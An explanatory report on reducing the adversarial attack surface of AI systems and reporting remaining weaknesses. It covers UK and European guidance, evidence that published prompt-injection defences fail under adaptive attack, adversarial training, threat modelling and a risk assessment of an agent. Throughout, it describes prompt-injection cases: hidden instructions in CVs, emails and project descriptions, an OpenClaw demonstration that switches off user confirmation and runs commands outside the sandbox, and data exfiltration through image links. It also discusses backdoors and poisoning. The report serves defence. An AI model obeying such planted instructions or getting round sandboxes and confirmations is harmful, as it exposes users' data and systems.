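# Reducing the adversarial attack surface of AI systems and reporting the vulnerabilities that remain

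## What are attack surface, residual vulnerability and risk owner?

Attackers can break into an AI system like any other software, with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. They can also leave the software intact and manipulate the trained model inside it by choosing its training data, the content it processes or the questions put to it. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately causing an AI component (the trained model and the code that directly supplies its input and reads its output) to err, leak data or act against its operator's wishes. Some of the weaknesses that make this possible have no complete fix. Official guidance in Britain and Europe therefore makes it the duty of the people who build and run such systems to reduce what an attacker can reach and to report the weaknesses that remain.

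The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or change its behaviour. A residual vulnerability is a known weakness that remains after the chosen defences are in place. The risk owner is the person or body with the accountability and authority to manage a given risk, and therefore decides whether to run the system with that weakness.

### From ordinary software to trained models

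Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing formally defined the attack surface of ordinary software in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They counted three kinds of resource. Entry and exit points are the pieces of code that take in data from outside or send it out, such as the function behind a login form. Channels are the connections an attacker uses to reach those points, such as an open network port. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files or database records, that an outsider can write and the program later reads, or that the program writes and an outsider can later read.

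A bare count would treat a search box and an administrator's console alike. Manadhata and Wing therefore weighted each resource x by a ratio:

r(x) = damage an attacker could do through x ÷ effort needed to gain access to x

The attack surface is then a set of three sums, one for each kind of resource. For a piece of code, the damage term depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort term depends on the access rights a caller needs. With made-up values, a function that runs as administrator (5) and that anyone can call (1) adds 5 to the total. Requiring a login (2) reduces that to 2.5. Designers can also remove the function or lower its privileges. Lowering privileges applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give a component only the access its present task needs.

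These numbers measure opportunities for attack, but not whether a program contains exploitable errors. A large attack surface doesn't mean that any exist, and even a program with one entry point may contain a fatal error. Shrinking the surface is still worthwhile because it protects against errors that nobody has found yet.

A trained model complicates this picture because its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that programmers write and colleagues can read. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, set out the consequences in 2022. Anyone who can alter the training data may be able to alter the model's behaviour. Developers may be unable to explain the model's logic, and they cannot check it against every possible input, since there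 could be billions. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the model or its training data from outside. A system that keeps learning in use becomes a new model each time it retrains, possibly several times a day, and its developers must then reassess its security.

In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the training set and users' feedback become untrusted data items, and every answer from the model passes through an exit point. The attack surface also includes the supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as components that may each contain vulnerabilities. In a demonstration cited in NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, researchers altered a language model to give false output, then uploaded it to a public model library disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. A developer who downloaded that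 file would have acquired the weakness before writing any code. Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) also warns of poisoned training data that corrupts a model's behaviour months after the attack.

### Four kinds of manipulation

**Evasion** is the use of a crafted input to make a deployed model produce a wrong output. For example, a classifier that identifies military vehicles in aerial photographs gets its inputs from a camera, so the ground below the aircraft is part of its attack surface. The US National Academies, writing on tests of AI for the US Air Force, warned that an adversary who faces strong cyber defences can still attack through camouflage, concealment or deception. A suitably painted tarpaulin might be enough to fool the classifier, and laying it out requires no access to a computer.

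**Poisoning** is tampering with training data or feedback so that the trained model misbehaves. SecurityWeek, summarising a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an attacker who plants abusive phrases in the conversation records a chatbot learns from, so that it treats them as common speech. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, a co-author of the taxonomy, told NIST that controlling "a few dozen training samples", a tiny part of the whole set, can be enough. A poisoned model may also have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Tests that never include the trigger are likely to miss the backdoor.

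**Extraction** is the recovery of a model's parameters, behaviour or training data by querying it. For example, if a company sells access to a model, a competitor can buy an account, send many queries, and train an imitation on the answers. The imitation saves the cost of building the original and gives an attacker a private copy to practise evasion on. Attackers may also use queries to try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data (membership inference) or to reconstruct samples of that data (model inversion).

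**Prompt injection** is text that a language model processes as content but obeys as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that someone other than the text's author asked the model to read. For example, a job applicant might add a sentence to their CV, in white letters on a white page, telling the assistant that summarises applications to recommend them above the other candidates. The model receives this sentence with the rest of the CV, but the recruiter doesn't see it.

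NCSC classifies prompt injection as evasion because both depend on a crafted input. They are worth separating because evasion makes a model misjudge its input, whereas prompt injection can let the attacker steer what the model does next. That is much worse when the model is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools and so act on other systems. The four names also don't cover the whole field. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, another NCSC paper has seven classes, including attacks on the hardware that runs a model and tampering with model files.

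### The email assistant, an invented example

In this invented example, a public body uses an AI assistant to answer the large volume of email it receives from the public. The assistant is an agent that reads each message, searches 12,000 case files for relevant information, opens web links and sends a reply without staff review.

Text can reach this model from anyone with an email account, anyone who controls a web page linked in an email, and the author of any old letter in a case file. Information can leave in the assistant's reply. It can also leave when the assistant opens a link, because the web address can include text from a file, and whoever runs the site will see it.

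Now suppose a man writes in about a parking permit and adds a paragraph telling the assistant to look up his former wife's file and include her new address in its answer. Four terms that people often use interchangeably come apart in this case:

- The **vulnerability** is the weakness itself: the model may follow instructions that it finds in an email.
- The **threat** is the man, or anyone else with a motive and the means to exploit the weakness.
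- The **inherent risk** is the likelihood and consequence of harm before any safeguard is in place. Here it covers disclosure from any of the 12,000 files.
- The **residual risk** is the likelihood and consequence of harm that remain after the chosen defences are in place.

Suppose the public body changes the search tool, in ordinary code outside the model, so that it returns only the sender's own file. The model is as easy to fool as before, so the residual vulnerability has not changed. The residual risk has fallen considerably because the tool will no longer return the wife's address to another sender, though it has fallen less if the tool identifies senders only by email address, which is easy to forge. If the body later gives the assistant a tool for issuing refunds, the residual risk rises even though the model is unchanged.

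A report to the person in charge therefore needs both quantities. That person can't tell how much harm to expect from knowing only that the model still obeys hidden instructions about one time in twenty. But a report that described the risk only as low would leave out a weakness that the next new feature could make serious.

### Who answers for what

The developer builds the model or system, and the operator deploys and runs it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard on the subject, uses nearly the same division and adds that one organisation can be both. End users are the people who use the system, at work or as consumers. In the invented example, a software supplier built the assistant on another company's model, so there are two developers. The public body is the operator, and its caseworkers are end users. The former wife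 is none of these, although she stands to lose the most. ETSI has a separate category, affected entities, for people who may never interact with the system.

The risk owner is the person who has the authority to act on a risk and is answerable for the consequences. An engineer at the supplier may understand the weakness better than anyone, but cannot decide for a public body to expose its residents to it. The body's head of IT may be able to switch the assistant off, but without being answerable for what happens to the people in the files. In the example, the risk owner is the director in charge of casework, who answers for the service and can halt it. She has to reduce the risk, accept it or refuse the system.

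Official documents are vague about who the risk owner is. NCSC wrote both editions of its principles partly for "risk owners", but neither introduction explains who they are. ETSI defines five groups (developers, system operators, data custodians, end users and affected entities), and the risk owner is not among them. An organisation that follows the ETSI standard fully therefore still has to work out who its risk owner is.

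### How the two duties entered official guidance

NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (August 2022) advised designers to arrange the wider system so that a compromised model could do only limited damage, if necessary by surrounding it with rule-based software. It conceded that such restrictions may make the model less useful, and warned that complete security would never be possible and that existing defences had significant limitations. NCSC announced a revised edition on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*. The new edition covers prompt injection, a concern that NCSC linked to the recent popularity of language models.

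The *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which NCSC published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed, explicitly include the duty to report remaining vulnerabilities. Users further down the supply chain usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in a component they did not build (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). Under the guidelines, providers should therefore apply what safeguards they can and, where they cannot mitigate a risk, tell those users what risk they are accepting. The guidelines also include the duty to reduce the attack surface, by restricting the actions an AI component can trigger and applying least privilege to its functions.

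The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then built a code on the guidelines. It consulted on the proposal from 15 May to 9 August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it, according to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. DSIT published the Code on 31 January 2025. Compliance is voluntary, as Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* notes. DSIT always intended to take the Code further, and submitted it to ETSI, one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards bodies.

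ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards organisations then formally approved a revised text, which gives it a stronger status, as CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* points out. ETSI adopted this text as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from design to end of life, and its requirements include both duties: an AI system gets only the permissions it needs to function, and developers must pass on the threats they cannot resolve.

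National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia adopted it early, with a national edition valid from 31 December 2025. The catalogue entry for that edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), shows no linked directive or regulation. On that evidence, EN 304 223 is a standard that organisations may choose to meet or customers may require by contract, and no European law depends on it directly.

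The British Code now lags behind the ETSI standard based on it. DSIT promised on the landing page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the text to mirror the standard, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January 2026 that this would happen soon. In May 2026 the page still listed no update since publication. The Code also remained voluntary, according to the account of UK law in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Long, Blythe and colleagues, 2026).

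Legislation may yet change that. On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI-related risks to essential services, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). An amendment followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a means of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. The amendment concerns incidents that have already occurred, and it is still unclear whether the later legislation will require anyone to report a known weakness before it causes one.

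## Why can known vulnerabilities not simply be fixed?

Programmers can usually fix an error in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and sending out an update, but a trained model has no such lines to rewrite. Its developers can train it further, mark its input or add checks around it. Each of these measures stops some attacks, but determined testers have usually found a way past them, and there are reasons to think they always will for one very common design.

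### From SQL injection to prompt injection

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he starts with SQL injection, an older weakness that looks similar. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and inserts whatever the visitor types into a command that finds a record. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

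Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and supplies the user's text separately as the value for the gap. The database engine never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains. The fix is complete because a database engine handles commands and data differently, which gives programmers a boundary to enforce.

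A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The operator's instructions and a stranger's email are both part of that sequence. Developers can label the email as data, train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or run a detector that looks for attacks. In David C's view, all of these try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

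SQL injection also shows that a weakness can cause damage for years even when it has a complete fix. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, because few websites were protected. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

### The confused deputy

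David C suggests treating prompt injection as a different kind of problem, which security engineers call a confused deputy: someone with lower privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. For example, an office print service might be able to read every file on the network because it prints for everybody. If a clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service checks only its own permissions, the service will print it for them.

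The classical confused deputy problem can be fixed by having the print service open each file with the permissions of the person who asked. The clerk's request then fails. This works because the service can identify who made the request.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it lacks that knowledge. In the invented example of the public body's email assistant, the man who wants his former wife's address is in the clerk's position. The man's paragraph and the public body's instructions reach the model in one sequence, and the model has no reliable record of whose authority each part carries. Ordinary code outside the model can still apply the sender's permissions, as the restricted search tool did in that example. David C therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and says that a system whose security can't tolerate the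 remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

He explains why nothing inside the model enforces the boundary, but not how often the model will get the boundary wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of 1,054 test cases, attackers succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. That is far too often for an agent with access to private files, but the model resisted most of the attacks.

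There is strong evidence that no present defence against this weakness is complete. The claim that no defence can be complete holds only for certain designs, and the claim that defences are useless is false. People who discuss this weakness often treat these three claims as one.

### Is any present defence complete?

The broadest test of current defences for language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce material that its developer forbids. USENIX Security, an academic conference, has since included the paper in its 2026 programme.

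The inventors of such defences had mostly tested them with either a fixed list of attack texts that had worked on earlier models or a general-purpose attack program that had little computing time and was not adjusted for the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to produce better candidates. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

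The table gives the results as attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal.

| Approach | What the defence does | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Marks off parts of the prompt, repeats the user's task or adds protective text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on attacks | Trains the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: success in every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
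| Detectors | Uses a separate model to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test to see whether the text has redirected the model | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with tools, fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. On the same benchmark, the success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% before the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. The defences were trained on or designed for known attacks, and they did not stop new ones.

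The detectors failed because many of the successful attack texts looked harmless out of context. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many more legitimate messages. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either. NIST (2025) adds that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case it adds less protection than it seems to.

Keeping a defense secret from attackers helped only a little. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. An automated attack with no knowledge of this check still succeeded 76% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

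Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so these rates can't be used to rank them. They gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how much effort that would take. A rate of 96% is therefore not the chance that a single email from a stranger will work. But a real attacker may also get feedback. The invented email assistant answers every message automatically, so the man can read each reply, change his wording and try again.

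Later reviews have not found a complete defence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 papers on prompt injection published up to October 2025. Of the 37 papers on attacks, 14 used automated search, yet researchers were still testing defences mainly against handwritten templates. A September 2026 preprint by Syed and colleagues still describes current language models as unable to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

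Nasr and colleagues tested defences that depend on a model, either the main one or a detector, to recognise the attack. Their results do not cover systems that confine untrusted text with code outside the model.

### Adversarial training for image classifiers

Image classifiers have a longer record, and a defence with a firmer basis. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a min-max problem:

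min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the images and labels the model is likely to receive.

The inner problem, the "max", is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. This method calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, returns any pixel that has passed the limit to within it, and repeats. The outer problem, the "min", is the defence, which adjusts θ so that the loss is low even on the attacked image. Training alternates between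 the two, so the attacks adapt to the model as it improves. According to Nasr and colleagues, image models trained only on fixed or weak attacks failed in much the same way as the three trained defences in their own tests.

If the loss is low for every change in S, no allowed attack can fool the model. This guarantee covers only the changes in S, and it depends on having found the worst of them. Projected gradient descent reliably finds changes that cause a high loss, but Mądry and colleagues could not rule out isolated changes that cause a higher one.

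The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can barely see. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every model, the leading model correctly classifies 93.68% of test images when they are unaltered (its clean accuracy) and 73.71% when they are under attack (its robust accuracy). An ordinary model on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

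The leading model dates from 2024 and still ranked first in the rankings cited by *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), although the leaderboard has no entries from after 2024 and may omit newer work. Even on this mature benchmark, scores depend on the attack used. Another model scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under a stronger one.

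Making a model more robust also usually makes it less accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 test described above, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. The best ordinary model, regardless of architecture, reached 99.5% accuracy. An operator who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the extra everyday mistakes would do more harm than the attacks.

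A model could also do well on this test and still fail in the field. The painted tarpaulin that might fool a classifier of military vehicles changes the picture by far more than 8 steps in 255, so it lies outside S, and the training does not guarantee that the model will resist it. For language models, S is hard even to define, because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. Searching for attacks also takes a lot of computation. One well-known method for attacking language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens, and repeating that for every example throughout training would be impractical.

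### Could any defence be complete?

Only a proof could show that every future defence will fail, and NIST cites several. One result is that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Another result is that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, so a detector doesn't avoid the difficulty. NIST concludes that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible unless designers make additional assumptions.

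Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof about prompt injection. Under the modest-sounding property they require, a model's decision to refuse a request or call a tool may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. For example, the same request should get the same decision in plain English and in a coded alphabet.

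Their argument has three steps. To keep instructions and data apart, the model would have to tell from its internal representation of a piece of text whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far the representations of the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible judge would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues also show that the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of the input, feeds untrusted text into the same calculation that determines tool calls. An attacker has infinitely many ways to encode a request, and no finite amount of training can guarantee that the model handles them all alike.

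The conclusion is plausible but less certain than a proof would make it. At the model's input, overlap is certain, because the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, the representation also depends on the surrounding words, and Pant and colleagues assume overlap there without proving it. Their last step shows only that training can't guarantee safety, not that attacks will often succeed. The work is also a preprint by independent researchers.

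*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a narrower class of defence, wrappers that rewrite each input before the model sees it. No wrapper can be continuous (similar inputs stay similar after rewriting), preserve utility and be complete all at once. The intuition is that a useful wrapper leaves harmless inputs alone, and if it treats similar inputs similarly, it must also leave alone some inputs at the boundary between harmless and harmful.

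Both papers leave some possible fixes open. Bhatt and colleagues' result does not rule out better training, a different architecture or a defence that gives up some usefulness. Pant and colleagues exclude three kinds of system from their claim: those that process trusted and untrusted text separately, those that block untrusted text from reaching the calculations that control actions, and those in which code outside the model authorises each tool call. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain buffer overflows, with changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages.

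The claim that no defence can be complete is too broad. It is well supported, though open to dispute, for a model that reads trusted and untrusted text together and whose output alone decides what happens. It is false for a system that can't perform the harmful action at all. If the public body in the invented example disconnected its assistant from the case files, no email could make the assistant reveal an address from them, but the assistant also couldn't answer most questions about a case.

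Image classifiers involve a similar trade-off. Some developers train models for which they can prove, on particular images, that no allowed change to the image will alter the answer. One such model on RobustBench, from 2020, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. NIST considers such formal proofs promising but notes that researchers still have to extend them to today's large models at an acceptable cost.

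### Are incomplete defences useless?

The same leaderboard, RobustBench, provides the clearest evidence that defences help. The ordinary model has a robust accuracy of 0%, the 2018 entry by Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04%, and the leading model from 2024 reaches 73.71%. All three faced the same standard attacks, so this is a real gain in resistance, at least to small changes in pixels.

Progress in language models is harder to judge. Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for different defences, because the defences act at different points in a system and the tests use different tasks and assumptions about the attacker. The attack success rates that developers publish for their own models are also hard to compare, because a newer model with a lower rate may be more resistant or may have faced a weaker test.

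Still, a defence can be useful without being complete. NIST argues that adversarial testing before release remains worthwhile despite the theoretical limits, because it can close off many routes and push the cost of an attack beyond what some attackers can manage. The three familiar kinds of protection for language models each do part of this:

- **Delimiters** mark where untrusted text begins and ends. David C reports that Microsoft found such marking made injection harder, even though a model can still follow instructions inside the marks.
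- **Instruction-priority training** teaches a model to rank the operator's instructions above anything it reads in a document. It can lower the rate of obedience to hidden instructions, but it creates no boundary that the model cannot cross.
- **Detectors** are easy to add and, as Nasr and colleagues accept, can block unsophisticated attacks. The weakest are lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always choose other words.

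An attack may take several attempts to succeed, and the failed tool calls can alert the operator. This is one reason David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does.

Adding more protection can make an agent slower, less useful or more expensive to run. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that the agent could not complete complex tasks. Defences that only processed text cost less to run but were easier to defeat.

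Wang and colleagues also found that many defences looked effective because the benchmarks rarely required an agent to act on what it read. Real work often requires this. In the invented example, people write to the public body to ask for things, such as having a form sent to a new address. An assistant that ignored every request in an email would be safe from prompt injection but unable to do its job. It has to act on some requests from strangers and reject others, and a clever attack looks like a request it should act on.

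Attackers can also try repeatedly. Suppose the hypothetical assistant obeys a hidden instruction one time in 20. A man who sends a single email will probably fail. If he sends 20, and each has the same independent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is about 64%. Halving the success rate to one in 40 would lower that to about 40%, which is an improvement, but the public body could not rely on it alone to keep the address private.

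## How is the attack surface mapped?

Security engineers map the attack surface through threat modelling. They draw the system, mark where untrusted material enters it, and trace each route from there to a possible harm. This shows the operator what an attacker could make the model do. The drawing covers the whole system because a manipulated model can do harm only through what the operator has connected to it.

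The NCSC advises designers to start with a rough threat model and refine it during development. They should document the AI component's inputs, outputs and limitations, then ask what would happen if its error rate suddenly rose. They also have to decide how they would notice the rise, since they can't rely on the model to detect its own errors.

### Drawing the map

The first step is to list the assets, meaning everything worth protecting. *General controls*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists the training and test data, the model's parameters, the records of experiments, and any text that software automatically adds to the model's input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the passwords and access keys an agent holds, which anyone who directs the agent can use.

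The second step is to draw a data flow diagram, with boxes for programs, data stores and outside parties, and arrows for the data that moves between them. Engineers traditionally separate data flow from control flow, the instructions that a program carries out. Language models don't separate the two, so *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 permission systems for agents, treats them as one. An analyst therefore has to treat all data that flows into a language model as a possible command.

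The third step is to mark the trust boundaries, the lines on the diagram where data passes between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees. Dehghantanha puts one on each side of the model. Web pages, uploaded documents and emails all count as hostile input. The model itself counts as an "untrusted code generator", and ordinary software has to check its output before anything runs. This second boundary is easier to overlook because the model belongs to the operator, but if a stranger may control what the model writes, the operator should trust its output no more than they trust the stranger.

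The analyst then lists every source whose content reaches the model and every action that the model's output can trigger. It helps to ask who could write to each source. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of attacker: a stranger who sends the agent messages, someone who controls content the agent will read, someone who tampers with a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. An attacker who only controls content may never use the system, so a list of its users would leave them out.

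Finally, the analyst traces paths from sources to harm. In one of Dehghantanha's examples, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant reads the description, the model issues the command, and the user's computer runs the attacker's program. The analyst can draw each step as an arrow, labelled with the technique and the conditions it needs, to show where a safeguard could block the attack.

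### Training, supply and retraining

A diagram of the running service covers only part of the surface. OWASP distinguishes attacks during development (including supply-chain attacks), attacks through the model's input, and conventional attacks on the running system. Its definition of the supply chain includes the skills (add-on capabilities) and outside services that an agent calls while it works. The development environment also needs its own map because data scientists often need real records there to train a model, whereas engineers normally keep sensitive data out of development environments.

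If operators retrain a model on data from live use, the map needs an arrow from live use back to training, with a trust boundary across it. Suppose the operator of the aerial classifier from the first section saves images from each flight and uses them, with the model's own labels, to train the next version. An adversary who fools the current model by hiding a vehicle under a painted tarpaulin also puts a mislabelled image into the next training set.

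Researchers were slow to study these later stages. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) reviewed 100 publications. Of these, 22 discussed risks in collecting and preparing data, 19 discussed risks in developing models, and only seven investigated distribution and maintenance.

### What MITRE ATLAS contributes

Analysts can trace only the attacks they think of. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a catalogue called ATLAS to help them. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker tries to achieve it). It also includes mitigations and case studies. An analyst can look up the techniques that might apply to each arrow on a diagram.

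*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, which MITRE now updates monthly. Users can also filter techniques by maturity to separate established attacks from emerging ones.

MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to four incidents and demonstrations involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, handle files and send messages on its user's computer. In one demonstration, clicking a link to a malicious page gave an attacker control of the user's computer. The page connected to the agent's local control program and changed its settings. The attacker could then switch off user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The agent's configuration therefore belongs on the list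 of assets. MITRE identified seven new techniques across the four cases, which suggests that ATLAS had been incomplete for agents of this kind.

Analysts who use ATLAS also have to do much of the work themselves. ATLAS concentrates on the AI component, so *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining it with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A realistic attack may begin with a stolen access key and reach the model later. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a rival framework, criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and for gaps in its coverage of agents. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five kinds of attack that ATLAS did not include in June 2025, including stealing prompts and inferring general properties of the training data. Later updates may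 have filled some of these gaps.

However, even an updated catalogue cannot set priorities for a particular system. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the criticism that ATLAS has no scoring system to rank threats by their impact. A general catalogue can list credential theft through an agent's tools as a threat, but the analyst still has to find out which credentials a given agent holds and how much harm their loss would cause.

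### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, offer a method for ranking the risks of a particular system. They adapted it from a NIST guide for US federal agencies, Ross's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. It has four stages:

1. **System analysis.** The analyst draws the data flow diagram and lists the assets.
2. **Impact assessment.** The people who depend on the system rate the damage if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means a quick recovery, and High means major disruption from which recovery is slow or impossible. The analyst turns these ratings into specific impact scenarios, such as a leak of customer records.
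3. **Attack trees.** Each scenario is the root of a tree. Below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, then techniques for each objective, then vectors, which are the places in this system where a technique could work. A hidden instruction in a support email is one vector.
4. **Scoring.** For each vector, the analyst judges whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether the attempt would get past the existing safeguards. A fixed table combines the two judgements into a likelihood of Low (1), Moderate (2) or High (3).

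The risk then follows from two formulas:

likelihood of scenario = min over objectives of (max over vectors of likelihood)

risk = likelihood × impact

The formula takes the "max" over vectors because an attacker will choose the easiest one, and the "min" over objectives because all of them must succeed, so the hardest one limits the whole attack. To lower the score, designers therefore have to make every vector for at least one objective harder. Van hamme and colleagues recommend also looking at the full set of vectors, because several moderate ones can add up to a risk that the formula misses.

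Van hamme and colleagues study a hypothetical developer who runs a small online booking business and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails and has full access to the production database. The analysis covers seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them rated High for impact. The table shows the three scenarios they scored in detail, all with High impact.

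| Scenario | Source of the threat | Safeguards | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | Default settings | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Sandbox with no network access | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Approved recipients only, and links in output filtered | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | Competitor | Default settings | High | Very High (9) |
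| | | Limits on database queries | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | Default settings | Moderate | High (6) |
| | | Read-only database role | Low | Moderate (3) |

In the first scenario, a customer hides instructions in an email attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The sandbox blocks a command that sends data over the network. But the agent can still email the data, because its email tool runs outside the sandbox, or put the data in the address of an image, which Telegram fetches automatically. The score stays at 9 until the developer restricts both routes. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays High even then, because the agent has to read customers' emails.

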